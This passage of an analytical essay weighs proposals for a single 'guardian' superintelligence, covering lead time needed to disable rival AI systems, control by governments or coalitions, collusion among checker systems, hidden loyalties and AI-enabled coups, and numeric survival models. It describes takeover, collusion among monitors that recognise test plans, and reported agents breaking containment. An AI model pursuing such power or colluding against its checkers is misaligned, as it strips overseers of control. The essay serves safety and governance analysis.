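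In one of the authors' examples, which we can read as days, an attack takes 100, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. They then suppose that both systems have fewer resources, so that attack and defence each take half as long again. The last row of the table changes only the lag:

| Situation | Attack time | Lag time + defence time | Does the leader prevail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 51 + 50 = 101 | Yes, by one day |
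| Fewer resources | 150 | 51 + 75 = 126 | No |
| Lag two days shorter | 100 | 49 + 50 = 99 | No |

A guardian is at a disadvantage in this race if making it safe takes time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that an aligned system may be slightly less capable than an unaligned one. If the guardian's developers in the original example spent an extra ten days on safety tests, its attack would be ready on day 110 after a normal takeoff, and the rival's defence on day 101.

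In the model, an "attack" is any action that permanently disempowers another system, including shutting it down without harming anybody. A guardian that prevents competing superintelligences is therefore an attacker, and must meet the condition against every rival. More rivals make this harder, especially if they have different weaknesses, because a method that disables one may not work on another.

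A guardian that only defended itself would need a much smaller lead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show that a rival's attack on a leader that chooses to defend succeeds only if

lag time + attack time < defence time

With the original numbers, the rival could attack on day 151. The leader would be ready on day 50, and would be ready in time even with no lead. But a guardian has to protect people as well as itself, and that may take far longer. If securing the world's water, hospitals and power grids took 200 days, the rival could attack 49 days before the work was finished. A guardian that can't protect people in time has to stop its rivals first, and for that it again needs the larger lead.

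The authors doubt that a leader would ever choose only to defend, since in their model a failed attack leaves it about as well off as a successful defence. A robustly aligned guardian would consider the failed attack worse if it started a war that killed people. The model also assumes that an attack is certain either to succeed or to fail, that the two systems meet only once, and that they cannot bargain. Its exact numbers matter less than the comparison between the two tasks.

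Countries with nuclear weapons are a separate obstacle. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) notes that a superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage only if it can undermine existing deterrents, nuclear ones in particular. A guardian that could not do this could not force a nuclear power to stop a training run. Neyman describes a weaker guardian for a world in which countries refuse to hand over the necessary forces. It would prevent wars by diplomacy instead of by shooting down missiles, and it would fail if countries invaded others despite its warnings.

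### Whether anyone has such a lead in late 2026

The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind. The real gap is harder to judge. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. No developer is publicly known to have a lead that would let its system stop all the others.

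Writers disagree about whether a lead of months would be enough. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks such a lead could be decisive if AI began to improve very fast, because a few months might then separate human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects several powerful systems instead of one, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware has physical limits and competitors are close together. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) gives the example of the United States, which had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union but could not dominate it.

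Under the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the two sides seem to disagree mainly about attack time. With a lead of 90 days, a system that can disable its rivals in ten days wins however quickly they prepare. With the same lead, a system that first needs two years to build factories and robots wins only if its rivals take more than 640 days to prepare their defence.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain why software favours the attacker when both sides make little effort, and may favour the defender when both make a lot. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. If attacker and defender each find one at random, there is only a 1 per cent chance that the defender has repaired the flaw the attacker uses. If the defender repairs 90, it stops an attacker who has found one flaw 90 per cent of the time, but one who has found ten only about 33 per cent of the time. The defender becomes safe when it has repaired nearly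 all the flaws.

In late 2026 defenders were far from that point. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) covers a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 per cent of these were fixed. Maintainers may have had little time to act on many of the reports, and a guardian with access to the software might repair it directly. But the count suggests that AI has so far sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them, which lengthens defence time relative to attack time.

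*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that small changes in the relative speed of attackers and defenders can have a large effect on the chance of at least one breach. It is hard to predict which side AI will speed up more, since many steps on both sides are already automatic. Defenders can also slow attacks by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting how fast data can leave a network or locking accounts. Attackers often move slowly themselves to avoid setting off alarms.

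A guardian's operators could find out that it is too weak before any attack. They could hide a training run or plant a flaw in a hospital network and see whether the guardian notices in time. A growing list of unrepaired flaws, or rivals catching up faster than the guardian improves, would also be warning signs. A guardian that is losing its lead will probably ask for more computing power and wider authority, and people would have trouble telling such a request from an attempt to seize power.

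### Who controls it

A guardian that acts on its own values takes orders from nobody, so no thief, general or election winner could turn it against people. Hinton doubts that people could keep control in any case, because he thinks much smarter systems would find ways around attempts to keep them submissive (Egan, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*).

Thompson argues that a lone superintelligence that cares only about its own aims would have a reason to tax people instead of destroying them, as a secure dictator does, because it benefits from everything they produce. That motive is not enough for a guardian, which must also protect people who produce nothing. Nor could anyone correct the superintelligence's values if they turned out to be wrong. People would discover the problem at their first serious disagreement with it, when it would be too late to change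 the design.

Control by one government or company would be quicker to set up than any treaty, and it would be clear whom to blame. But the controller could abuse its power, and rivals might act before the guardian is finished. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that a state with sole possession of superintelligence could reshape world affairs on its own terms, and that rival leaders may take preventive action. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares this with the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war. It gives reasons to doubt that states would act this time, since superintelligence is still theoretical and destroying a rival's programme may not be feasible. But it considers the risk greatest if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, as a guardian under construction might be.

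If one country controlled the guardian, the signs of failure would be that the guardian enforced rules more strictly against other countries than against its owner, or that the owner used its surveillance in trade negotiations. Outsiders could look for secret instructions only if the owner let them inspect the system.

Neyman would prefer a coalition of the major powers to control the guardian. They would first negotiate a document setting out its duties, then monitor its training closely enough to be confident that nobody had added a hidden instruction. Neyman compares this with the US Constitution, which the states accepted despite deep conflicts over slavery and representation because almost any compromise was better for them than no union. One reader asked what the guardian would add to an ordinary treaty, since countries can already threaten to punish whoever breaks one. The reader's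 best answer was that an AI might enforce the rules without exploiting its position, for example by never using its surveillance for anything else.

Countries could also form a coalition instead of relying on a guardian. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which states would stop forbidden projects. It allows narrow military strikes as a last resort, and other members would review each one. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises Plan A, a verified agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until about 2040. Companies in several countries would reach similar capabilities and would have to publish how they train their strongest systems. This plan would give up the lead that a guardian depends on. Hinton has supported a broadly similar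 idea. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, he joined 400 scientists who called for a global organisation to contain AI.

One reader of Neyman's essay argued that each founding member of a coalition would be tempted to defect and build a stronger system in secret, so the guardian would have to watch its own founders constantly. The reader thought a coalition could be a useful interim step but would not be stable for long. It would be failing if inspections started late, members delayed access to data centres, or the guardian waited for a vote during an attack.

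Adding more controllers would not necessarily improve control, because a hundred governments that can't tell whether the guardian is lying would oversee it no better than one. Rost compares a superintelligent authority with a central bank. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but it still answers to a legislature, and politicians can replace its leaders, so one check can make up for another. With a superintelligence, people could not follow its explanations, judge its answers or be sure that a penalty would work. All three checks depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate what they see, so they fail together. Judging the authority by results, as people judge a central bank by inflation, might not work either, because it might understand the measures better than they do and be able to influence them.

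### One guardian or several

A single guardian never has to settle a dispute with another, and no threat is missed because two guardians each consider it outside their mandate. But if the single guardian fails, all the protection it provides is lost at once. Neyman suggests that separate systems could handle separate threats, with one watching for engineered diseases, another for unsafe AI, and a third mediating between governments.

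If each of three such systems has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all three work is about 86 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for a single, equally reliable guardian. The chance that all three fail is about 1 in 8,000, compared with 1 in 20. Separate systems are better if people could survive one gap long enough to repair it, but worse if any gap would be fatal. They would tend to fail on threats that no one system was responsible for, such as an unsafe AI that designs a disease and bribes an official to release it.

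Another version gives two powers a guardian each. If neither the United States nor China would trust a shared system, a Chinese guardian could oversee the United States and its allies while an American one oversaw everybody else. Neyman doesn't know who would settle their disputes, for example if the American guardian moved to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese one moved to stop the American guardian. One reader preferred guardians with separate territories, so that people could move to the territory that suited them. That would work only if each territory kept its borders open, and a lax guardian could let a dangerous system escape into the other territories. Two guardians would fail if they reached a stalemate or made deals with each other at the expense of smaller countries.

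Neyman's last version splits the guardian into three AI systems, like the three branches of the US government. One system decides what to do to keep the peace, another checks that the decision is within the mandate, and a third carries it out. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler describes a similar division for large tasks. Competing AI models propose plans and criticise them, people choose a plan with advice from other AI systems, specialised agents carry it out in small steps, and further systems monitor the work and report to people. No system in this scheme is a superintelligent agent that people would have to trust.

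The parts could conspire, but Drexler argues that designers can make this very difficult. Conspiracy is easiest among a few similar systems that can talk freely, meet repeatedly, watch each other's actions and succeed even if some refuse to join. Designers can instead use many systems with different histories and opposing goals, limit their communication, and ensure that one honest critic is enough to expose a plot. Drexler thinks they would want most of this anyway, because varied critics also produce better answers.

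The reply is that similar systems fail together. If three checkers each miss a bad plan 20 per cent of the time and fail independently, all three miss it 0.8 per cent of the time. If they are copies with the same blind spot, all three miss it 20 per cent of the time, so the extra checkers add nothing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came close to meeting all of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion, so their attack doesn't refute the argument. But it does show that limits on communication can fail, because OpenAI had meant those agents to work separately.

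Drexler developed the argument for systems that answer questions, and a guardian is a harder case. It has to act repeatedly, often within hours, in a world that all its parts can observe, so they would have many chances to learn how the others behave. Having people choose every plan would make it safer but might make it too slow to stop an attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also note that the same alignment method may not work on very different systems. Developers who build the deciding, checking and acting systems from different models may therefore have to solve the alignment problem three times.

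Collusion would be hard to detect from approvals alone, because a checker that always approves may be reviewing good plans. The operators could test for it by inserting plans that clearly exceed the mandate and recording how often each checker objects. A checker that used to reject such plans and now approves them has stopped working, whether because it is colluding, because it has the same blind spot as the system it checks, or because it recognises the test plans and has learned that they don't matter.

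## What concentrated power would cost

A guardian with a clear mandate and honest checkers could still be dangerous, because it has to be stronger than every other AI system. Its controllers could abuse that strength or use it to make their own values permanent. A mistake in its alignment might last forever. Other countries might start a war to stop anyone from finishing it. Each of these dangers has a serious reply, although some replies are much stronger than others.

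### Alignment can make misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that alignment, which developers usually treat as the remedy for dangerous AI, can replace one danger with another. They consider an AI that outperforms people at every kind of intellectual work and could dominate humanity if it tried. Such an AI may take power for itself if its goals differ from the ones its designers intended, but if it does what its operators want, they may use it to dominate everyone else. The operators couldn't do this with a misaligned AI, because it would not reliably carry out their plans.

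The argument depends on whose goals the AI pursues. A guardian that serves 300 people in one government has no reason to limit the harm it does to anyone else when pursuing what those 300 want. If it instead serves every being whose interests matter morally, there is nobody outside the group for it to sacrifice. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore describe a tradeoff that varies with the circumstances, and do not think alignment always makes misuse more likely.

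People can change an AI's goals after its developers have trained it. Developers mostly align today's models by training them on ratings of their answers, and the same method can teach a model harmful goals. A small amount of further training can undo a current model's safety training. Someone who stole a guardian's weights, the numbers that training produces, could alter a copy as easily as its designers could.

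Developers could train the guardian to resist such changes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect a superhuman AI with a firm goal of resisting misuse to succeed most of the time. But a guardian that refuses changes will also keep its own mistakes, and many safety researchers want an AI that people can correct. Anyone who can correct a guardian can also redirect it, so a correctable guardian may end up obeying a thief.

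Mild alignment in every system relies on the same training methods, so it has this problem too, but it limits what one theft can achieve. Someone who redirects the guardian faces no system of equal power, while someone who redirects one of a hundred roughly equal systems still faces the other ninety-nine, unless they are copies and the same trick works on all of them.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see more promise in measures that make both takeover and misuse less likely, such as slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments before a release, and making companies liable for harm. These measures would help whichever approach developers chose.

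### Seizing power with AI

People who seize power by force have always needed soldiers to occupy the ministries, officials to keep collecting taxes, and engineers to keep the electricity on. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails. AI systems that did these jobs would remove that check, and a guardian AI would already have the surveillance and weapons that a coup needs.

A small group could get control of such systems in several ways. A head of state could order the armed forces to use AI that obeys whoever holds that office rather than the law. Employees of an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model, and nobody else might notice until the model acted on it. Or a government and a company could keep the strongest system to themselves, leaving nobody else able to resist. According to Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, preventing AI-enabled coups by small groups is more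 important than preventing slower, more diffuse concentration of power, such as rising wealth inequality.

Anyone who tried this would also take a large risk by trusting AI systems to seize power on their behalf, with few people left to supervise those systems. If the systems had hidden goals, they could keep the power. A coup that ended with the human leader in charge would be evidence that the systems were obedient, but attempting one would make both human and AI takeover more likely.

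The best reply is that a guardian could prevent coups. Eric Neyman's peacekeeping guardian, for example, would stop a dictatorship from using AI to make itself permanent. But it can do this only once it works and follows its mandate. While it is still in training, a few hundred engineers and officials may be able to change what it will protect, and they would have the most to gain from doing so.

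### Whether secure power makes people better or worse

Most people would expect a tyranny if one person gained control of an obedient superintelligence. Some defenders of concentrated power disagree, because they think completely secure power would improve most people who held it.

Past rulers were often cruel for money or out of fear. Russian nobles lived off their serfs' labour, and some of the worst abuses came from nobles who were close to financial ruin. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for its rubber. Many kings knew that they and their families might die if they lost the throne. Rulers also caused disasters because their subordinates misled them. A Soviet regional party chief promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals to reach the target that he crippled production in the following years.

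A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would not need anyone's labour, fear a revolt or lack accurate information. Such a ruler could make everybody rich with one order and would hardly notice the expense. On this view, the ruler need only wish other people slightly more good than harm, as the defenders believe the vast majority of people do. The ruler could also reflect for centuries, hear criticism without feeling threatened, and ask an honest adviser whether the critics had a point. The AI would flatter the ruler only if asked to, so the ruler would know that the flattery had been requested.

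One advocate puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent. The advocate gives a very bad outcome a 1 to 10 per cent chance, mainly because a sadist might gain control. The advocate considers these figures very uncertain and would prefer that nobody build superintelligence until people understand it better. If severe misalignment were not a danger, the advocate would be undecided between concentrating powerful AI and spreading it.

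Opponents also cite Leopold II, who ruled Belgians and Congolese at the same time but treated only the Belgians well. His character was the same in both places, so opponents blame his far greater power over the Congolese. Defenders can answer that he wanted the Congo's rubber, which could also explain the difference. Opponents add that the early United States did not need Native Americans' labour, and this did not protect them. Defenders can answer that settlers wanted their land, which an all-powerful ruler could easily do without. But a ruler who needs nothing from people also has no practical reason to keep them, and might prefer to create other creatures.

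The claim that rulers would become better people is weaker than the claim that they would have less reason to be cruel. Wealthy people today are safe from hunger and violence, yet many still worry about status and what others think of them. Moral progress often begins with discomfort, which a ruler could always avoid. One critic imagines a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask for and faces difficulty only when they request it. Nobody would expect that child to grow into the best version of themselves. An adult ruler would start with more sense, but how they developed might depend on which questions they happened to ask and how their AI answered. The AI could lead the same person towards Confucianism, Christianity or a new ideology of its own.

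Defenders reply that the ruler does not have to improve, because ordinary goodwill and unlimited resources would be enough. This is a better argument, but it depends on someone with ordinary goodwill gaining control. Struggles for power tend to favour ruthless people, as the defenders accept.

The estimate of 1 to 10 per cent also covers one ruler who keeps power indefinitely. If an elected office controlled the guardian, each new office-holder would bring another chance of a terrible one. At 5 per cent each time, the chance of at least one terrible office-holder in ten would be about 40 per cent, and that person could abolish the elections. Frequent elections would protect people only if the guardian enforced them.

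### Whether spreading powerful AI avoids the problem

Supporters of concentrated power have a stronger case when they compare it with the alternative. If many people had AI that could invent weapons or build even stronger AI, someone would eventually use it for a devastating attack. Defences would have to work against every kind of weapon. If ten new kinds of attack became possible, and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of being easier to stop than to carry out, there would be only about a 35 per cent chance that all ten were easier to stop.

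Otherwise, someone would have to stop people from building the weapons. As laboratories and computers become smaller and cheaper, inspectors would have to watch more places more closely. Whoever ran this surveillance could also use it to control people, so spreading AI widely would end in concentrated power anyway.

Opponents reply that defences also improve. Someone else's AI could find a cure for an engineered virus, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. Larger weapons are easier to detect, and even now only powerful countries can build nuclear weapons. Access to AI would also help ordinary people rely on themselves and resist abuses on a small scale.

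The disagreement is partly about whether there are cheap weapons with no affordable defence, which nobody knows. Restricting the strongest AI at first is the more cautious choice, because a government can lift a restriction, but nobody can take back a model that millions of people have downloaded. However, a government that gains this much power may not want to lift the restriction.

Even if thorough surveillance is necessary, one person need not control it. A few AI systems could do the enforcing while a legislature, or several countries, decided what they were allowed to enforce. Monitoring systems might also reveal only the answers to security questions, with encryption to prevent any single party from reading the underlying data. The argument from dangerous weapons therefore supports a strong enforcer, such as a narrow guardian, but not an absolute ruler.

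### Fewer values shaping the future

If a few people control a guardian, their values may shape the future at the expense of everyone else's. Forethought has tried to estimate how many people should share power over the long-term future, and suggests about 10,000 to a million. The estimate assumes that these people differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people alive today do.

In Forethought's main model, there are three types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" have the right values and use most of their resources to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched. "Easygoers" care about our own galaxy but not much about distant ones, so they leave those to the others. If *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals divide the distant resources equally, the future achieves this share of its possible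 value:

*B* / (*B* + *R*)

To be a bodhisattva, a person needs a strong commitment to doing good, a sound way of reflecting on their values, and the right starting moral intuitions. Forethought guesses that 0.1 to 50 per cent of people have the commitment, 10 to 50 per cent of those reflect well, and 1 to 100 per cent of those have the right intuitions. Multiplying these gives a range from one person in a million to one in four. Forethought thinks rivals may be about as common.

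Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, one in 10,000 is a rival, and everyone else is easygoing. If *N* people hold power, the average share of possible value is

½ × [1 − (1 − 0.0002)^*N*]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the group includes at least one bodhisattva or rival. The half appears because the two types are equally common.

Forethought also considers "destroyers", who could ruin everything by themselves, for example by triggering a physical catastrophe that spreads through the universe. It guesses that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million would be a destroyer. The last column of this table, calculated from the same model, assumes one in 100,000:

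| People who share power | Average value without destroyers | Average value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | almost 0% |

Adding people to the group helps until it almost certainly includes a bodhisattva or a rival, and makes little difference after that. If some people are destroyers, though, adding more people eventually does harm. Averaging over its whole range of guesses, Forethought found that the best number of people was about 10,000. It gives this result less weight than the others because it thinks a single person probably couldn't destroy as much as the result assumes.

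Other considerations lead to similar numbers. Goods that everybody values slightly become easier to fund as more people contribute, and Forethought expects this benefit to grow up to about a million people. People also reflect better when they have equals who disagree with them, and most of this gain comes from having ten to a hundred powerholders instead of one. A larger group is more likely to include someone who will search every moral tradition for ideas the others have missed, and such people might be as rare as one in 10,000.

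Most of these inputs are guesses, and Forethought's best guess for the ideal number is higher than its models produce. The models leave out unfairness, the crimes people may commit to gain power, and the kind of person who tends to gain it. They probably also make small groups look better than they are. People who seize power together are likely to share a background and an ideology, so a hundred of them may add little more variety than one.

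Anyone who disagrees with Forethought about morality would also define the types differently. The optimists about secure power think good values are less rare than Forethought guesses, because they expect most people to reach broadly similar and generous values after long reflection. If half of all people would become bodhisattvas, a single ruler would have a 50 per cent chance of being one, and the case for sharing power would be much weaker. Nobody has observed how centuries of reflection change a person's values, so this disagreement may last.

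The numbers in the table refer to people, not AI systems, and a guardian could let many people share power. In the table, destroyers are the only reason to keep the group small. A guardian that reliably stopped destroyers and left other decisions to people would make it safer for a million people to hold power. But a guardian that served a single government would reduce the number of people who hold power.

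### Nothing left to correct a mistake

If one of a hundred roughly equal systems has the wrong goals, the others may be able to restrain it, but nobody could restrain a guardian. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish two kinds of alignment. A *statically* aligned system has the goals that people hold now and may keep them after people change their minds. If governments had built such a guardian in 1900, it might still be defending colonial empires. A *dynamically* aligned system changes its goals as people change theirs. It would accept correction, but the people it followed could also misuse it more easily.

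Concentration can also make a mistake harder to find. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out that a single organisation usually puts less into looking for flaws than many organisations do together, so an AI can deceive it more easily. A single guardian would also be an obvious target for attack and extortion, and the people who ran it would compete for control, which often favours the most ruthless.

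Having many AI systems makes it less easy to correct errors than it seems if most of them are copies that share a flaw. It also leaves the world open to attacks that a guardian might have stopped. Still, people can replace a flawed model while other systems of similar strength are running, whereas under a guardian they would have to persuade the flawed system itself to allow this.

### Living under a superintelligence that doesn't care

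If a guardian AI turned out not to care about people at all, how it treated them would depend on what they could still offer it. Thompson models this with a superintelligence that wants zinc owned by people and can either buy or steal it. The AI buys the zinc as long as a government can credibly punish theft.

If the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby, the risk of driving people away restrains it only if it is patient enough. Suppose that stealing everything brings in *S* once and only *s* in each later year, while taking a moderate share brings in *T* every year. The AI's patience is a number *δ* between 0 and 1, the value it now places on a unit of zinc it will receive next year. It takes the moderate share if

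*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

For example, if *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, it shows restraint when *δ* is at least two-thirds.

The same inequality applies to a single superintelligence for a different reason. People can't leave, but if it takes everything, they lose their reason to produce more. A patient AI would therefore tax them instead of taking everything, and Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be patient. In the formulas, rivals matter most if the AI is impatient, because people who have lost everything can then escape to a rival that takes less. Under a single AI, they go on losing everything.

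In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People protect themselves by producing just enough to live on, so there is little to steal. A patient AI then pays in advance for the zinc it wants, and an impatient one leaves people alone. Thompson says people fare worse in each successive case, but this is doubtful because, by the model's own payoffs, people paid in advance do better than people who pay tax.

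All these protections rely on the AI wanting something that people produce. If machines could make zinc without people, the AI would lose little by stealing. In the example, *δ* must be at least 0.92 when *s* is 35, and no amount of patience is enough when *s* is 40, the same as the tax. Thompson answers that a superintelligence would still gain by leaving simple work to people, because it would have better uses for its abilities. That is true only while people use less land and energy than the machines that could replace them.

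The model also suggests a problem with giving a guardian a fixed term. Thompson warns that a short-sighted superintelligence would take more from people, although some researchers want AI to have short-term goals so that it has less reason to seek power. A guardian that didn't care about people might likewise take everything it could before its authority expired. A time limit therefore works best for a guardian that already cares about people.

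### War before the guardian is finished

Building a guardian could provoke a war, even if the builders meant well. Governments have sometimes started wars to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and a finished guardian would give its builders one. They may promise to use it only to keep the peace, but other countries would have to rely on that promise after they had lost the ability to resist.

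*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes how the danger could grow before anyone attacked. Countries can count each other's missiles, but the strength of an AI system is much harder to measure, so both sides might believe they would win. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. Some analysts fear that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence work perfectly. Others expect simple countermeasures to prevent this. Even an unfounded fear of losing its nuclear weapons could lead a government to use them early in a crisis.

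Even a frightened government might not launch a preventive attack, because cyberattacks may do too little damage and bombing data centres in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power. Governments that don't believe in superintelligence are also less likely to start a preventive war, but their disbelief makes them careless about losing control of AI.

Taiwan makes this harder, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory. A country that feared its rival's guardian might try to cut off the chip supply instead of attacking data centres, and a crisis over Taiwan could then become a war.

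A guardian requires its builders to become stronger than everyone else, which will frighten their rivals unless those rivals help to build it. Mild alignment in every system doesn't require anyone to gain that advantage. There would still be a risk of war without a guardian, because the United States and China may race for AI superiority anyway, and either could come to fear the other's lead.

### What a limited mandate and shared control would change

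People could try to reduce these costs by giving the guardian only a few duties, by sharing political control over it, or by doing both:

| Cost | Effect of a limited mandate | Effect of shared political control |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse by controllers | Makes improper orders easier to recognise, but leaves the guardian just as strong | Helps if each partner can block harmful orders |
| Loss of moral variety | Leaves most decisions and resources with people | Helps most if the partners are unlike each other |
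| A mistake nobody can correct | Leaves fewer judgements to get wrong | Gives more people a chance to find it before launch |
| War during construction | Reassures rivals only if they can verify it | Removes much of the motive if every major power takes part |

A limited mandate does most to protect moral variety, because billions of people could go on disagreeing under a guardian that only keeps the peace. But the guardian's duties could expand. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* notes that large institutions tend to take on more duties, citing the ethics boards that review research on people.

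Sharing control of the guardian can make abuse more or less likely, depending on how many controllers must agree. Suppose each of three controllers has an independent 10 per cent chance of being terrible. If any one of them can give orders alone, the chance that a terrible person can misuse the guardian is 27 per cent. If all three must agree, the chance that all are terrible is 1 in 1,000. But one terrible controller could then stop the guardian from protecting people, so ordinary protection should continue without a vote, and only new powers should need everyone's consent.

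Control could also be shared well beyond a few leaders. A legislature could set the guardian's priorities, or AI representatives could vote on behalf of individual citizens. These arrangements would have to begin early, because the guardian's engineers and their political superiors could otherwise give it hidden loyalties before the legislature had any say. The legislature would be better protected if its members could inspect the training instead of just receiving a finished system.

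Shared control would reduce the risk of war only if it included the countries most likely to attack. An agreement among the United States and its allies would spread power within the alliance but still alarm China. If the United States and China both took part, each would have less reason to strike but would still be tempted to build a rival system in secret.

Neither measure removes the danger of a mistake that people discover after the guardian has started work. The mandate and the controllers limit what it is supposed to do, but it must still be strong enough to overrule every other system. If it stops following its instructions, those limits no longer protect anyone. Making the guardian weaker would reduce this danger, but a guardian that is too weak could not stop the attacks it was built to stop.

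## Putting numbers on the choice and dividing the effort

A guardian strong enough to stop every other AI system could also cause a global catastrophe if it failed. Whether to build one therefore depends on how likely it is to fail compared with the systems it would restrain.

### One aligned system in ten

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. People can live either under one superintelligence that has defeated all the others or among a large population of superintelligences. Under the single system, they have a 10 per cent chance of being safe, while in the large population about a tenth of the systems will share their values.

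Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be safer in the large population of superintelligences. A critical mass of aligned systems might be enough to protect people, and even without one, people might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small countries do. The main danger is that the superintelligences might fight long wars with one another and kill people as bystanders. If such wars were likely enough, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a one-time gamble on a single system might be safer.

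In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that almost no AIs will care about people, far fewer than 10 per cent, so making more of them doesn't help.

Both arguments fit the same formula. If each of 22 systems independently has a chance *p* of being aligned, the chance that at least one of them is aligned is 1 − (1 − *p*)²²:

| Chance that each system is aligned | Chance that at least one of 22 is aligned |
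|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 20% |
| 0.001 | 2% |

If each system has a 0.001 chance of being aligned, people would need about 2,300 independent systems for a 90 per cent chance that at least one is aligned. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the chance for each system, which this calculation can't determine.

However, one aligned system may not be enough to protect people from attack, because even at a rate of 0.1, about 20 of the 22 systems would not share human values.

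### Survival with and without a guardian

The following model compares the two routes on safety from attack. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not forecasts.

Suppose there are *N* ordinary AI systems, and each is harmless with probability *q* over some period. One harmful system is enough to destroy everything. Without a guardian, people survive only if all *N* systems are harmless, which has the probability

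*q*^*N*

Now add a guardian that stops a share *b* of harmful attempts and is trustworthy with probability *g*. If it is not trustworthy, people lose everything. An ordinary system now causes a disaster only if it is harmful and the guardian misses it, which has the probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*). The chance of survival is

*g* × [1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)]^*N*

The guardian is worth building if this is larger than *q*^*N*. With a hundred systems and a guardian that stops 90 per cent of attempts, the results are:

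| *q* | Survival without a guardian | Survival with a guardian | Guardian pays if *g* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 0.37 × *g* | 0.00007 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.90 × *g* | 0.40 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.99 × *g* | 0.91 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.999 × *g* | 0.99 |

The safer the ordinary systems are, the harder it is to justify a guardian. When each has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, people probably won't survive without protection, so even a guardian that is as likely to fail as to work is worth the risk. At 0.1 per cent, people will probably survive anyway, and the guardian becomes the main danger.

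The guardian's effectiveness affects the decision less. At *q* = 0.99, a guardian that stops only half of all attempts needs a probability of being trustworthy, *g*, above 0.60 instead of 0.40, and one that stops every attempt still needs a *g* above 0.37. At *q* = 0.999, even a guardian that stops every attempt needs a *g* above 0.90.

These thresholds look less strict when we compare the guardian with one ordinary system. At *q* = 0.999, an ordinary system has a 0.1 per cent chance of being harmful, while the guardian can have an almost 9 per cent chance of failing and still be worth building. As long as the total danger is small, the guardian is worth building if it is less than about *b* × *N* times as likely to fail as one ordinary system, which is 90 times in this example. A guardian as reliable as an ordinary system would easily meet this threshold, because it would remove most of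 the danger from a hundred systems and add only the danger of one more.

A guardian will probably fail more often than that. An ordinary system only has to refrain from harm, but a guardian needs robust alignment, controllers who don't abuse it, and protection from thieves. If it needs all three, and their chances are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, *g* is about 0.58. That is enough at *q* = 0.99 but far too low at *q* = 0.999.

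### How many separate chances there are

The case for a guardian in this model depends on the hundred systems being a hundred separate chances of disaster. If they come from a few families, and all the systems in a family turn harmful together, there are fewer chances. The next table assumes *q* = 0.99 for each family and a guardian that either stops a whole family or misses it, with a 90 per cent chance of stopping it:

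| Independent families among the hundred systems | Survival without a guardian | Guardian pays if *g* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With five families, the guardian is the better choice only if it is at most about four times as likely to fail as one family. If all hundred systems are copies that fail together, the guardian has to be more reliable than they are. Those copies might also be harder to stop than a single attacker. A guardian that had to stop a hundred simultaneous attacks separately, with a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, would almost certainly miss at least one.

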